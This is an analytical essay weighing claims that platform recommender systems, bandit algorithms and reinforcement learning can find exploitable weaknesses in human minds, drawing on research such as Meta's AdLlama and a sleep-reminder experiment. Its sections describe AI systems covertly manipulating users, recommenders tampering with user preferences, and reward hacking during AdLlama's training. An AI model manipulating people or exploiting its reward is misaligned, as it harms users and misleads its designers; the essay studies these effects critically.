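# Machine learning, automated experiments on social media users, and the exploitability of human cognition

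## The claim that machines can easily find vulnerabilities in human minds

Social media platforms such as Facebook, YouTube and TikTok use recommender systems, software that chooses and orders what each user sees. These systems assemble a separate feed for each person using behavioural data, which are records of what users do on a platform, such as clicks, viewing time, scrolling and replies. Platform companies also experiment on their users. In an A/B test, a company shows randomly chosen groups of users different versions of something and compares what they do. Engineers also build learning systems to increase a number called the reward, such as clicks or time spent. A bandit algorithm tries several options and, while still testing, shifts traffic towards those that earn the most reward. Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to increase its total reward over time, so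 the system may choose an action that brings less reward now if it leads to more later.

Most of these automated experiments serve mundane purposes, such as picking a thumbnail, but their potential to find vulnerabilities in human thinking is disputed. These vulnerabilities are regular features of thought that someone else can use to steer a person. Magicians, salespeople and fraudsters have known some of them for centuries. A few writers on AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, argue that software experimenting on millions of people can easily discover new ones and perhaps already has. An author who signs as "trevor" gives the fullest version of this argument in a series of posts that began in 2023 on LessWrong, a discussion forum popular with AI safety researchers.

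### The argument in the posts

In *One example of how LLM propaganda attacks can hack the brain* (2023), a post about large language models, the software behind chatbots, Trevor calls the evolved brain "a kludge of spaghetti code" and infers that most or all people must have exploitable "zero days". In computer security, a zero-day is a flaw that attackers can use before the software's maker has had time to fix it. In the longer *AI Safety is Dropping the Ball on Clown Attacks* (2023), Trevor adds that any evolved mind would have such flaws, even that of a slow-thinking alien made of crystals. Trevor argues, however, that no species would get far in finding its own flaws until it surrounded its members with sensors and recorded their behavior for hours a day.

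A news feed is a controlled environment because millions of people use the same interface. Each scroll past a post produces a curve of speed over time. Trevor argues that with billions of hours of such records, differences of a few milliseconds between different kinds of people become detectable patterns instead of noise. Webcams, heart-rate readings and eye movements would provide more data.

Software can then show different combinations of posts to different people and keep the combinations that change some measured quantity. Trevor thinks this can turn up entirely new methods of influence as well as better versions of old ones. An academic psychologist can run only a few studies and so needs a good idea before starting, whereas a platform can run studies until one works, and nobody has to know why it worked. On this view, research is no longer held back by the shortage of insightful people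 or by the replication crisis, psychology's discovery that many of its published findings fail when other researchers repeat the experiments. Elsewhere in the same post, however, Trevor says that a handful of psychologists would have to keep interpreting and labelling the data, and that they would still miss some discoveries for years.

Trevor expects results to carry over between people, so an attacker can try a method on a target without much prior study if it has worked on similar people. Trevor estimates that the work requires only one software engineer who understands bandit algorithms and one data scientist. The necessary data is scarce, and Trevor believes that only Facebook, Amazon, Microsoft, Apple, Google and the largest intelligence agencies hold enough of it securely.

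*Helpful examples to get a sense of modern automated manipulation* (2023) adds a second mechanism, which Trevor takes from a post by another LessWrong author, Zack M. Davis. Suppose a survey measures three attitudes, A, B and C. Across the whole population, A and B are unrelated but each is correlated with C, and among people with the same C, A and B are also related. The natural explanation is that A and B both cause C. A propagandist who knows this can change C by influencing A or B, and knows that influencing C won't change A or B. Davis's reasoning is statistically sound, at least where no hidden cause distorts the correlations. Trevor replaces the survey answers with scrolling speeds, but offers no measurements showing that scrolling speeds reveal beliefs well enough for the method to work.

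The last part of the argument is that the manipulation would stay hidden. Users who understood the risk would withhold their data or leave, and platforms measure departures closely, so a system optimised to keep users would drift away from anything that felt manipulative. In Trevor's illustration, a feed could show accurately what is popular about 98 per cent of the time, and the resulting trust would let it determine what becomes popular in the remaining 2 per cent. In a shorter restatement, *(4 min read) An intuitive explanation of the AI influence situation* (2024), Trevor borrows three goals that the former technology worker Tristan Harris described in the documentary *The Social Dilemma*: to keep people scrolling, to bring them back with their friends, and to sell advertising. Trevor adds a fourth, moving opinion in any direction that someone can measure. The first three have an obvious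 business reason, whereas a platform would pursue the fourth only if somebody wanted to move opinion.

Trevor concedes that a world with this technology would look much like a world without it, because a working system would hide itself, and concludes that the burden of proof lies with anyone who thinks minds are safe. That is a reasonable approach to security precautions, but a weak argument about what has happened. If the visible evidence is about equally likely either way, it cannot move anyone far from their initial opinion, let alone to near-certainty.

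The idea of the platform as a laboratory is older than these posts. In *Mark Andrejevic*, Childress (2014) interviewed the media scholar for the American television programme *Frontline*. Andrejevic called internet users "lab rats" and described websites that constantly test combinations of advertisements and contexts on controlled groups. He expected data mining to produce correlations that nobody had anticipated and perhaps nobody could explain, and he imagined companies learning at what hour, or in what mood, a person gives way to a particular appeal. Trevor supports his case with a long quotation from Andrejevic's earlier chapter on "ubiquitous surveillance" in the *Routledge Handbook of Surveillance Studies* (2012). In the quoted passage, Andrejevic writes that much will depend on whether the power to predict people turns into the ability to manage them, and he calls this a bet that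 marketers and state agencies were making. He held most of Trevor's premises a decade before Trevor did, but left the conclusion open.

### The clown attack

The posts develop one example of a vulnerability, which is that people shy away from ideas they associate with low-status people. In a "clown attack", someone who wants to discredit an idea arranges for ridiculous or despised people to be seen voicing it, while respected people ignore or mock it. Others then drop the idea without examining it. Trevor's main example is the hypothesis that Covid-19 escaped from a laboratory, which for a time many people knew mostly as a talking point of the political fringe.

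Trevor is more than 70 per cent confident that clown attacks are prevalent and that governments or intelligence agencies in particular use them deliberately, and more than 90 per cent confident that the human brain is highly vulnerable to them. Trevor also draws a much larger conclusion, presenting clown attacks as a case study "proving" that AI companies have probably already invented powerful technology for steering thought, deployed it and tested it at scale.

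The clown attack cannot prove that machines can easily find vulnerabilities in human minds, because a person thought it up without platform data or a bandit algorithm. In *Helpful examples*, Trevor describes it as "low-hanging fruit for me to discover and write about". Trevor also admits to having no way of knowing what such an algorithm would find without running one, which only the few organisations that hold the data can do. The October 2023 post claims that running a clown attack takes no AI but inventing techniques of that kind does, yet the only technique on offer was invented without AI. The clown attack is evidence that human judgement has weak points, which few people doubted, but not that automated search can find them. Trevor labels most of the other scenarios hypothetical. In one, an algorithm discovers that posts against Vladimir Putin reduce draft-dodging among Ukrainian men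 better than posts in favour of Ukraine do, but nothing suggests that any real algorithm has found this.

The examples are thin even as recent history. Trevor suggested that right-wing clowns might become the people most associated with the Snowden revelations, the 2013 leak about mass surveillance by American intelligence. After a commenter pointed out that the *Guardian*, the *New York Times* and several popular television programmes had covered Edward Snowden favourably, Trevor retreated to calling the case an illustration of a worrying trend. The laboratory-leak case was stronger. One reader estimated a 70 per cent chance that somebody had deliberately carried out a clown attack, probably in that case, but saw no evidence that such attacks were widespread or that AI companies used them. Another thought that genuine clowns produce most of the effect unprompted. Trevor agreed that most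 clowns are not attacks and counted this as a strength, because it gives an attacker cover. It does, but it also means that an investigator who sees clowns defending an idea learns almost nothing about whether anyone sent them.

Trevor did offer a test in *Helpful examples*, predicting with 95 per cent confidence that American, Russian or Chinese companies or agencies had already used automated strategies of this kind to steer opinion on the war in Ukraine or on Covid. A reader asked whether the "Twitter files", internal documents about the company's moderation and its contacts with officials, would count. Trevor said no, because those documents showed informal censorship, and added that if nothing more sophisticated had happened, the model was wrong. Trevor deserves credit for saying what would count against the theory, but only a leak or a confession could confirm the prediction, and the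 theory itself explains why there might be neither.

### Replies and counter-replies

Readers disagreed sharply about the October post, which a list of links on the August post shows with a score of 74 on LessWrong and minus 17 on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many of the same people write. Several commenters wanted a shorter version with sources. One asked for the proof behind the repeated phrase "mathematically provable". Trevor explained that it meant something provable with mathematics, a "statistical induction", and restated the claim that with enough behavioural data in one place, an optimising algorithm can steer people in measurable directions as long as they stay in the environment the data came from.

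The sharpest critic wrote that "basically nothing in it is true" and rejected the analogy with software, arguing that a zero-day in an operating system can give an attacker total control of the machine, whereas people are far more robust. The critic suggested that the human counterpart of a zero-day is something like junk food, which exploits a real weakness in appetite and gets a person to eat perhaps 5 per cent more calories a day. That figure is illustrative rather than measured, but the critic is right to distinguish finding a weakness from gaining control. The critic added that people have been able to discredit an idea by associating it with a low-status speaker throughout our evolutionary history, and that we have coped.

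Another commenter answered that the 5 per cent proves little, because religions, parties and nations already move people to act against their own interests with ordinary tools, and there are many possible degrees of influence between what political campaigns achieve now and total control. A third reader, trying to restate Trevor's view more calmly, suggested that it concerned slow, diffuse effects that are small in each person and visible only across a population, but could still decide whether a movement succeeds or fails.

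That version deserves to be taken seriously. If a feed changed the vote of one user in 200, hardly anybody would notice a change in themselves or their friends, but among 100 million voters that would come to 500,000 votes, more than enough to settle a close election. This argument supports only part of what Trevor wrote. The October post also warns individual readers that attackers could rewrite their values, and urges them to cover their webcams and give up social media. An effect on one person in 200 wouldn't let an attacker reliably control any particular person, and it would be useful only to someone who could reach the 100 million.

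After a long exchange with a commenter who described the brain as noisy and chaotic, Trevor conceded that the exploits in the post were "very squishy and unreliable" compared with real zero-days, and that the term should have appeared far less often or not at all. But Trevor maintained that unreliability need not matter much to an attacker who can keep trying, which is why an hour a day on social media would be dangerous when one glance at a screen is not. A reader of the August post had suggested that a trick that works on some people with a shared insecurity may never work on everybody, since not everyone is hooked on social media and nobody is hooked all the time.

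The commenter who called the brain chaotic also argued that companies have strong financial reasons to predict and steer what people buy, yet targeted advertisements still miss most of the time. YouTube had not even worked out the commenter's religion. Trevor replied that uncannily accurate advertisements had frightened users away in the mid-2010s, so platforms learned to show poorly matched ones to avoid this. This is possible, but advertisers pay for results, and a theory that treats bad targeting as evidence that platforms can target well could fit any observation. Records of how feeds and advertisements affect people are better evidence than either side's impressions.

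### Persuasion, manipulation and social engineering

Not all influence is objectionable. Persuasion changes someone's mind or behaviour by giving reasons that the person can inspect and reject. Manipulation works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement, though scholars dispute the exact definition. Social engineering, a term from computer security, means deceiving or pressuring people into acting against their interest, for example by giving up a password. Phishing is a common form in which the attacker sends a message that appears to come from a trusted sender, such as a bank or employer.

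*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan et al., 2023) gives the most useful overview of the dispute over what counts as manipulation by AI systems. It sorts the existing definitions by incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so raises the reward it receives in training. Researchers can look for this incentive by drawing a causal diagram. If a path runs from the system's actions, through the user's state of mind, to the reward, then changing that state of mind is one way to increase the reward. A system with this incentive may still not act on it, because training may stop too early or the system may be too weak to find the strategy.

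Intent separates a system that influences people by accident from one that does so systematically. Carroll and colleagues attribute intent to a system if observers can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective, which requires no theory of machine consciousness. One proposal they review, by co-author Henry Ashton, requires that the system had alternatives, can observe the result, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from it. A more practical check is to block the system's usual route to influence and see whether it finds another. For courts and regulators, *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) also suggests less direct approaches, such as considering the designers' intentions, the product's purpose, the user's intentions, or foreseeable effects, much as the law of negligence does.

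Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues use it to distinguish manipulation from persuasion, in which the person knows about the influence and accepts it, and from coercion, in which the person knows about it and does not accept it. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) bases its whole definition on covertness, treating AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective hidden from the user. In *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), Franklin, Tomei and Gorman regard covertness as a good proxy for manipulation on average but warn that relying on it sometimes backfires. A gambler can know exactly how a slot machine keeps people playing and still keep playing. Manipulation does not require lying either. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, a person who wants to keep a friend off a plane can do so by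 talking about real recent crashes.

Harm is the hardest of the criteria to apply, although it sounds the simplest. On one account, an action harms people if they would have been better off without it, so whether a feed harms its users could depend on whether it is compared with a chronological feed, a random one, a competitor's, or no platform at all. Some influence that bypasses deliberation also seems beneficial. For example, when a government makes organ donation the default, registrations rise greatly, mostly because people do not bother to change a default.

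Three familiar cases show how the criteria come apart.

| | Clickbait headline | Engagement-ranked feed | Phishing message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive | The publisher earns money from clicks | The software earns reward when users click or stay | The sender gains a password or a payment |
| Intent | The writer plans for the click | Unclear: the software may only repeat what earned clicks before | The sender plans the deception |
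| Covertness | Partial: readers know the game but not what the headline leaves out | High: users rarely know why a post appears | Essential: the message fails once the recipient sees who sent it |
| Harm | Usually a wasted minute | Disputed: it depends on the comparison | Clear: lost money or access |

The phishing message is both manipulation on any of these definitions and social engineering. The headline is a mild case that some people would call ordinary salesmanship. The feed is the difficult case, and Trevor's argument depends on it. Carroll and colleagues think it plausible that ranking software has learned to recognise and promote posts with anger and sensational wording because they hold attention. They note that companies have had to demote angry and clickbait content by hand. They also allow that supply and demand, or the way posts spread through networks, may explain some or all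 of the pattern. Such a feed can promote a writer's manipulative headline to millions of people without anyone at the platform intending it.

### Five questions inside the claim

Trevor's claim combines several claims that could each be true or false independently, and people often treat evidence for one as evidence for the rest. It can be split into five questions.

1. Does the learning loop exist? The claim requires platforms to feed behavioural data into software that experiments on users and changes what it shows them according to the results. It also matters what the software measures, since a system that counts clicks gets no direct signal about beliefs.

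2. How often does the search find anything? Trying a million combinations of posts helps only if some reasonable share of them work and the measurements can tell a real success from a lucky one. Trevor assumes a high yield and gives no rate.

3. How large are the effects? The usual measure is the effect size, which states how much a treatment changes an outcome, either in percentage points or in standard deviations (the usual spread between people). An effect can be too small to matter to any one user and large enough to matter to a country. Laboratory experiments, in which a trained adversary tries to steer people's choices, can show how far influence goes under favourable conditions, and field experiments how much of it survives in ordinary life.

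4. Does manipulation arise unasked? An engineer who asks only for more viewing time might get a system that changes its users so that they watch more. Researchers call this user tampering when a recommender system changes its users' preferences in order to earn more reward later. Testing for it on live users is slow and ethically awkward, so researchers often turn to a user simulator, a model that they train or prompt to respond as users would.

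5. Who can do it? If the method needs the data of a whole platform, the list of suspects is short and regulators know their addresses. Trevor mostly takes this view, but the August 2023 post also says that any foreign intelligence agency could easily deploy networks of automated accounts on somebody else's platform, and an agency that does so has no need to own the data.

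## How platform software learns from experiments on its users

Platforms run the learning loop that Trevor's argument requires, and their engineers have published a good deal about how it works. The software logs what each user does, predicts how that user would respond to each of many posts, chooses which to show, observes the response and updates its predictions. It chooses again every time someone opens the app, but may update its predictions in batches.

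X, formerly Twitter, is the easiest large platform to examine because it has released much of its code. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced what the 2025 version does when a user opens the "For You" feed. The software first gathers about 1,700 candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from strangers. It drops duplicates, posts the user has already seen and anything more than 48 hours old. For each remaining post, a model predicts 15 probabilities, such as the chance that this user will like the post, reply to it or repost it. The post's score is a weighted sum:

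$$\text{score} = w_1p_1 + w_2p_2 + \dots + w_{15}p_{15}$$

Each *p* is a predicted probability, and each *w* is the value the company puts on that kind of response. A few multipliers then adjust the score. With the default settings, for instance, a reply from a stranger keeps 56 per cent of its score (0.75 × 0.75). The highest-scoring posts go into the feed along with advertisements.

The weights determine which user behaviour the software optimises for. Bekavac and Mayer cite a 2023 analysis by S. Messing, who found documentation in which a reply counted 27 times as much as a like. With those weights, a post with a 5 per cent chance of a like and a 1 per cent chance of a reply scores 0.05 + 0.27 = 0.32. A post with a 20 per cent chance of a like and a 0.1 per cent chance of a reply scores 0.20 + 0.027 = 0.227, so it ranks lower. The released 2025 code sets all 30 weights to zero, and X supplies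 the real values when the software runs. X can also supply different values for different groups of users, so it can experiment with the software's goal as well as with the posts. X published newer code in January 2026, and PPC Land, a trade publication, reported that the new code's ranking model uses an architecture from Grok, the language model made by X's sister company xAI.

### A/B tests and bandit algorithms

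Records of ordinary use show only what people did with the posts they happened to see, so a company runs an A/B test to find out what effect a change would have. It randomly assigns each user to one version. The groups should therefore be alike in age, mood and everything else, and a difference between them too large to be luck must come from the version.

Suppose a platform has 100,000 views to distribute among three posts and does not know that 2.0, 2.2 and 3.0 per cent of viewers would click on them. An A/B test with an even split shows each post about 33,333 times and collects about 2,400 clicks in all. Alternatively, the software can show each post 10,000 times, which brings about 200, 220 and 300 clicks, and then give the other 70,000 views to the leader, which brings about 2,100 more, for a total of 2,820. Showing only the best post from the start would have brought 3,000. Engineers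 call the shortfall "regret", which is 600 clicks for the even split and 180 for the other plan.

A shorter test would waste fewer views on the weaker posts but would pick the wrong post more often. With 10,000 views each, the best post leads almost every time, although the 2.0 per cent post beats the 2.2 per cent one by chance about one time in six. With 500 views each, the expected counts are 10, 11 and 15 clicks, and the best post fails to lead roughly three times in ten, in which case a platform that stopped testing would keep showing the wrong post.

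The crudest bandit algorithm tests posts for a fixed period and then shows only the leader. A slightly better one shows the current leader most of the time but gives a small share of views to posts picked at random, so it can still correct an early mistake. Thompson sampling, which many companies use, shifts traffic gradually. For each post, the software keeps a range of click rates that fit the data so far. Before each view, it draws one rate at random from each range and shows the post with the highest draw. At first the ranges are wide and overlap, so every post gets views. As clicks accumulate, the ranges narrow, and the software almost never shows a clearly weaker post.

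None of these methods shows why the winner works. The 3.0 per cent post may have the clearest headline, the prettiest picture or a false promise, but the software has only three counts of clicks and views. Trevor is right that a platform can find something that works without anyone understanding why. But that lack of understanding limits what the platform can do next, because a click count for one post doesn't show how to write another.

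### Taking account of who the user is

A plain bandit looks for the post that does best on average. A contextual bandit also uses what the platform knows about each user. *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) sets out the method for Yahoo's front page. At each visit, the algorithm receives numbers describing the available articles and the user, including the user's past activity and stated demographics. It picks an article, sees whether the user clicks and adjusts its estimates. It learns nothing about how the user would have responded to the articles it did not show.

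Their algorithm, LinUCB, estimates the chance of a click by multiplying each of those numbers by a learned coefficient and adding up the results. It then adds a bonus for uncertainty and shows the article with the highest total:

$$\text{estimated click rate} + \alpha \times \text{uncertainty of the estimate}$$

The bonus gives little-known articles a trial, and it shrinks as evidence comes in. A larger α makes the software explore more.

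In the three-post example, suppose students make up a fifth of the audience, and 6 per cent of them click on the post with the 2.0 per cent average, against 1 per cent of everybody else. A plain bandit would drop that post, but a contextual bandit would show it to students and show the 3.0 per cent post to everybody else. The contextual bandit would get up to 3,600 clicks from 100,000 views, compared with at most 3,000 for the plain bandit.

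Real gains are usually smaller. Li and colleagues tested their algorithm on more than 33 million recorded events from a period when Yahoo showed some visitors random articles. It earned 12.5 per cent more clicks than a bandit that used no information about the user. The advantage grew when data was scarce, because the algorithm could apply what it had learned from one user to others with similar characteristics. This supports Trevor's premise that results carry over between people, at least for clicks on news articles.

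### Rewards that arrive later

A bandit treats each view as a separate bet. Reinforcement learning also counts what happens afterwards. Engineers usually give it a total of the form

$$r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

where *r*₁ is the reward now, *r*₂ the reward at the next step and so on. The discount γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose one video is certain to be watched, after which the viewer closes the app. Another has only a 60 per cent chance, but viewers who get it go on to watch two more videos. A bandit that counts immediate views picks the first video, with a reward of 1. With γ at 0.9, reinforcement learning values the second at 0.6 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.31 and picks that.

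*RecoMind* (2025) describes such a system on a video streaming platform. An A/B test on 40 million users compared it with software that looked only one step ahead. Users of the system watched 8.85 per cent more videos, and "long watches", defined as those lasting more than ten seconds, rose by 15.81 per cent.

Gains can be tiny when the recommendation system is already mature. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, tested reinforcement learning on a fifth of its users to strengthen their ties with particular creators. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) reports that average watch time rose by 0.131 per cent and weekly retention, the share of users who come back, by 0.021 per cent. For somebody who watches for an hour a day, that is less than five extra seconds of watching. The company's engineers still call a 0.02 per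 cent gain in retention highly significant, because it amounts to a great many people on their platform.

A company can also target later behaviour without full reinforcement learning, by training its model to predict a delayed response. Pinterest, where users save pictures to collections, trained its model to predict whether users would return to a saved picture on the same day or within a week. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) reports that clicks on such return visits rose by 0.95 to 1.42 per cent in a two-month test with about 12 million users in each group.

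Software that optimizes for long-term results usually serves users better than software that optimizes for the next click, because people tend to leave a feed that disappoints them. Optimizing for the long term may also reward software for changing what users want, and researchers have to test for this separately.

### AdLlama

In all these systems, people write the posts and software chooses among them. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, has also used click data to train a language model that writes ad text. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov et al., 2025) describes the model, called AdLlama. When an advertiser types a text into a tool for advertisers, the model suggests variations, which the advertiser can use, edit or ignore. Facebook then tests up to five versions on users and shows the better performers more often.

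The training data came from an older feature that let advertisers submit several texts of their own for the same advertisement. This gave Meta pairs of advertisements that had the same picture, title and target audience and differed only in the main text. If one had a higher click rate, the wording was probably the cause. The team kept English texts with at least 2,000 views each and assembled about 7 million pairs.

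They used the pairs to train a reward model, a second model that gives any advertising text a score. It turns the difference between two scores into a probability that the first text will draw the higher click rate:

$$P(\text{text 1 beats text 2}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and training adjusts the scores until the probabilities match the recorded winners as closely as possible. The reward model picked the better text in about 57 per cent of pairs it had not seen, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance.

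Even with 7 million comparisons, the model picked the winner of a pair only slightly more often than guessing would. This is partly because the data are noisy. A text with 2,000 views and a 3 per cent click rate gets about 60 clicks, give or take eight by chance, so the recorded winner of a close pair is often the worse text. The low accuracy also suggests that there is a limit to how well anyone can predict an advertisement's success from its wording.

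The last stage was reinforcement learning. AdLlama wrote variations, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm adjusted AdLlama to raise the average of

$$r(x,y) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}}) - \alpha\,\text{length}(y)$$

Here *x* is the input and *y* is the text AdLlama generates in response. The first term is the reward model's score. The second is a penalty for moving away from the starting model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much AdLlama's probabilities for its next words (π) differ from the starting model's (π_ref), and β sets the strength of the penalty. Without such a penalty, a model can learn to produce odd text that happens to score well. The third term penalizes length, because the model tended to write texts that were too long.

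The penalties did not fully work. After a certain number of training steps, the scores kept rising while the texts became repetitive or irrelevant. This is reward hacking, in which a system exploits errors in its reward instead of doing what the designers wanted. To deal with it, the team used a small number of human judgements and a second reward model, trained on different data, to choose an earlier version of the model.

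Meta then ran a ten-week A/B test from February to April 2024 on 34,849 advertisers in the United States. About half received AdLlama, and the others received an imitation model trained to copy curated examples of rewritten advertisements. Advertisers with AdLlama had click rates 6.7 per cent higher, at roughly 3.3 clicks per hundred views compared with 3.1. If the two models were equally good, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about three times in a hundred (p = 0.0296). The reported standard error gives a wide range for the gain, from about 0.7 to 13 per cent.

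The study shows that the loop works at scale and can write new text as well as choose among existing text. Millions of small reactions from Facebook users were used to train a model, and other users then clicked more often on ads written with its help. No text reached users unless a human advertiser chose it.

The AdLlama experiment does not show that the gain in clicks came from manipulation. An ad can draw more clicks because it names the price, describes the product clearly or makes a false promise, and the click rate does not distinguish between these causes. The team used clicks as the reward because purchases are rare and therefore noisy, so the reward did not measure even the advertisers' real goal. The wording may not explain the whole gain, because advertisers with AdLlama created 18.5 per cent more variations (about 19.9 each against 16.8), which gave Facebook's delivery system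 more versions to choose from.

Jiang and colleagues trained AdLlama on experiments that had already ended, in what they describe as a single offline round. A later system at Meta adds a live test. In *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* (2026), Lee, Samson and colleagues had a language model write variations on human-written promotional emails, using a predictor built from past A/B tests to guide the revisions. They then ran Thompson sampling on 50 versions, ten human and forty from the language model, with 5.1 million recipients. The best machine-written version had an open rate 45.1 per cent higher than the best human one. The best of forty versions would tend to beat the best of ten even if both writers were equally good, so the figure overstates the difference in skill.

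The winning version could be identified only from users' reactions in the live test. The predictor had ranked it 19th, and the version it ranked first came 43rd out of 50. In simulations based on these results, an even split and Thompson sampling were about equally good at finding a version that beat the best human one. But with 100,000 emails and 40 versions, Thompson sampling lost about 65 per cent less engagement to weak versions during the search.

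### A sleep reminder that increased late-night viewing

A recommender system learns from whatever its users do, including what they do only because someone has intervened. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studies a case of this on one of China's largest short-video platforms, which has more than 400 million daily users and offers a typical user about 400 videos a day. The platform's software scores and ranks videos much as X's does posts, and viewing time is one of the responses it predicts.

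In the spring of 2022 the platform ran a campaign against late-night viewing. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded clips, most under thirty seconds, gently telling viewers to go to bed. Between one and five in the morning, the software added a constant to the clips' ranking scores for a randomly chosen tenth of users, until a clip had appeared once in that user's feed. Everyone else kept the normal ranking. The researchers compared 100,000 users from each group. About 18 per cent of the treated users received a clip, against 2 per cent of the others.

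Late-night use in the treated group rose by 14.75 per cent during the campaign week, and total use by 2.18 per cent. Total use stayed about 1 per cent higher for six weeks after the campaign, and late-night use was still 3.6 per cent higher in the eighth week.

Luo and colleagues' explanation is that the campaign gave the software data it had been unable to collect before. If the software underestimates a user's interest in celebrities, it seldom shows that user celebrity videos, so it collects hardly any evidence that would correct the estimate. The campaign forced it to show clips to users who would otherwise seldom have seen them. Their responses entered the training data, and the software changed their feeds after the boost had ended.

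The changes in the feeds fit this account. Recommendations shifted towards games, anime and sport, and away from books, cars and farming. Categories that had often appeared alongside celebrity content in people's feeds before the campaign generally gained more. Viewing of live streams, which the altered ranking did not cover, stayed the same, which counts against the idea that the clips simply made people fonder of the platform.

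Random assignment provides strong evidence that the campaign increased viewing. It is less certain that this happened because the software learned more about users' tastes, since the researchers could see what it recommended but not how its internal estimates changed. Celebrity videos' share of recommendations rose by 1.5 per cent in the campaign week, compared with 3.9 per cent for games. People who stay up later may also watch more of whatever suits late-night viewing, which would change the mix even if the software learned nothing new about their tastes. The researchers expected the software to learn most about people who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates lean that way, but the differences between groups are too small to distinguish from chance.

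The size of the effect is also puzzling. If the clips caused the whole effect, a single short video nearly doubled late-night use among people who saw one because of the campaign. Luo and colleagues concluded that the clips' role as advertising for celebrity content could not explain the pattern by itself, though they could not rule out that it contributed.

Still, the case shows that the loop requires little intention. The platform's staff wanted people to sleep, and at most about one recommendation in 400 changed on the day a treated user received the boosted clip. The ranking software had data on viewing time but not on sleep, and the campaign succeeded as measured by viewing time.

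### What the loop cannot see

A learning system optimizes only what its reward measures, so it can't directly select for or against other effects, even if they are large. Two posts with the same predicted clicks, replies and viewing time get the same score on those predictions, even if one leaves its readers with a false belief. If false posts draw more replies, the software will promote them without any record that anybody believed them.

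The behaviour that platforms record is an imperfect guide to what people want. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) argues that clicks and views mostly capture quick, emotional reactions, so a model that learns from them learns little about what people would choose on reflection. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young American adults designed feeds around the values of imagined users. Their comments suggested that platforms keep using engagement measures because these suit their business, not because they reflect what users care about.

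Companies can change the measure their software optimises. Around 2012 YouTube moved from clicks to watch time and session length. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, give two explanations that may both be true: clicks had rewarded misleading thumbnails, and longer sessions meant more advertisements. They write that it is still unresolved whether watch time tracks satisfaction any better. Some platforms now survey users with questions such as "Is this worth your time", and *Bonsai* (2025) describes how they train models to predict how other users would answer. The reward then includes users' own judgement, but a survey can miss harms they have not noticed.

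Beliefs are harder to target. X's 2025 code includes a label for whether a post leans left or right, and the software can record how many posts of each kind a user received when X switches that feature on. Bekavac and Mayer found nothing in the released code that uses the label for ranking. Ranking by the label still wouldn't measure a user's opinions, because it describes the post, and a person can read a hundred left-leaning posts and disagree with them all. To steer opinion with this loop, a company would first have to measure it, either by asking people or by inferring it from their behaviour. Scrolling speed, which Trevor uses as a stand-in, would reward a system for changing how people scroll, whether or not their opinions changed.

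## Estimating how often a blind search finds something that works

Whether this loop can "easily" discover ways to manipulate people depends on how many versions it must try before one works. Nobody has published that figure for manipulation. But technology companies have published success rates for their ordinary A/B tests, which give a rough idea of how often untested ideas work.

Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer had worked on tens of thousands of tests at Airbnb, Booking.com, Amazon and Microsoft. Their paper *A/B Testing Intuition Busters* (2022) reports how often a tested idea improved the measure the company cared about. The rate was about a third at Microsoft, 15 per cent at Microsoft's search engine, Bing, about 10 per cent at Booking.com, Google Ads and Netflix, and 8 per cent on Airbnb's search team. These figures are approximate, because companies count successes differently and never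 know the true rate.

Most of these successes are small. In *Power Analysis is Essential*, Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues (2026) estimate that a change to a website typically has an effect of under 1 per cent, and rarely more than 2 or 3 per cent. These are relative changes, so a 1 per cent gain raises a click rate from 2.00 to 2.02 per cent.

A blind search could succeed less often than this, because employees proposed these ideas expecting them to work, whereas there is no reason to expect most random combinations of posts to work. It could also succeed more often, because these companies had already made the easy improvements to their products, while a company that had never tried to steer opinion would not yet have found the easy ways to do it. I would therefore treat 10 per cent as a starting guess that could be several times too high or too low.

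### Sample sizes and false winners

Small gains are expensive to detect. Engineers often use this rule for the number of users (or views) that each version needs:

$$n = \frac{16\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

Here σ² is the variance of whatever the company measures, and δ is the smallest difference it wants to detect. With that many users, a test has an 80 per cent chance, called its power, of detecting a real difference of size δ. The rule also assumes the usual 5 per cent significance threshold, under which a useless version has a 2.5 per cent chance of passing as an improvement.

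For a click rate *p*, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*). Detecting a rise from 2.0 to 2.1 per cent therefore takes 16 × 0.0196 / 0.001², or about 314,000 views per version. Detecting a rise from 2.0 to 3.0 per cent takes about 3,100, because a difference ten times as large needs a hundredth of the views.

Suppose a company tests 1,000 versions against its current one, and 100 of them truly work. At 80 per cent power it finds 80 of those. Of the 900 that do nothing, 2.5 per cent pass by luck, so about 22 false winners join the 80 real ones. If only 10 of the 1,000 versions worked, the company would find 8 of them along with about 25 useless ones. Kohavi and colleagues did this calculation for the published success rates:

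| Company | Success rate | False share of winners at 80% power | False share of winners at 20% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 33% | 5.9% | 20.0% |
| Bing | 15% | 15.0% | 41.5% |
| Booking.com, Google Ads, Netflix | 10% | 22.0% | 52.9% |
| Airbnb search | 8% | 26.4% | 59.0% |

A company with plenty of users can remove most false winners by testing the winners again. In the first example, about 64 of the 80 real winners would pass a second test of the same size, along with, on average, fewer than one of the 22 false ones. So the platform Trevor describes, which runs studies until one works, would also need to retest its winners, which a large platform can easily do.

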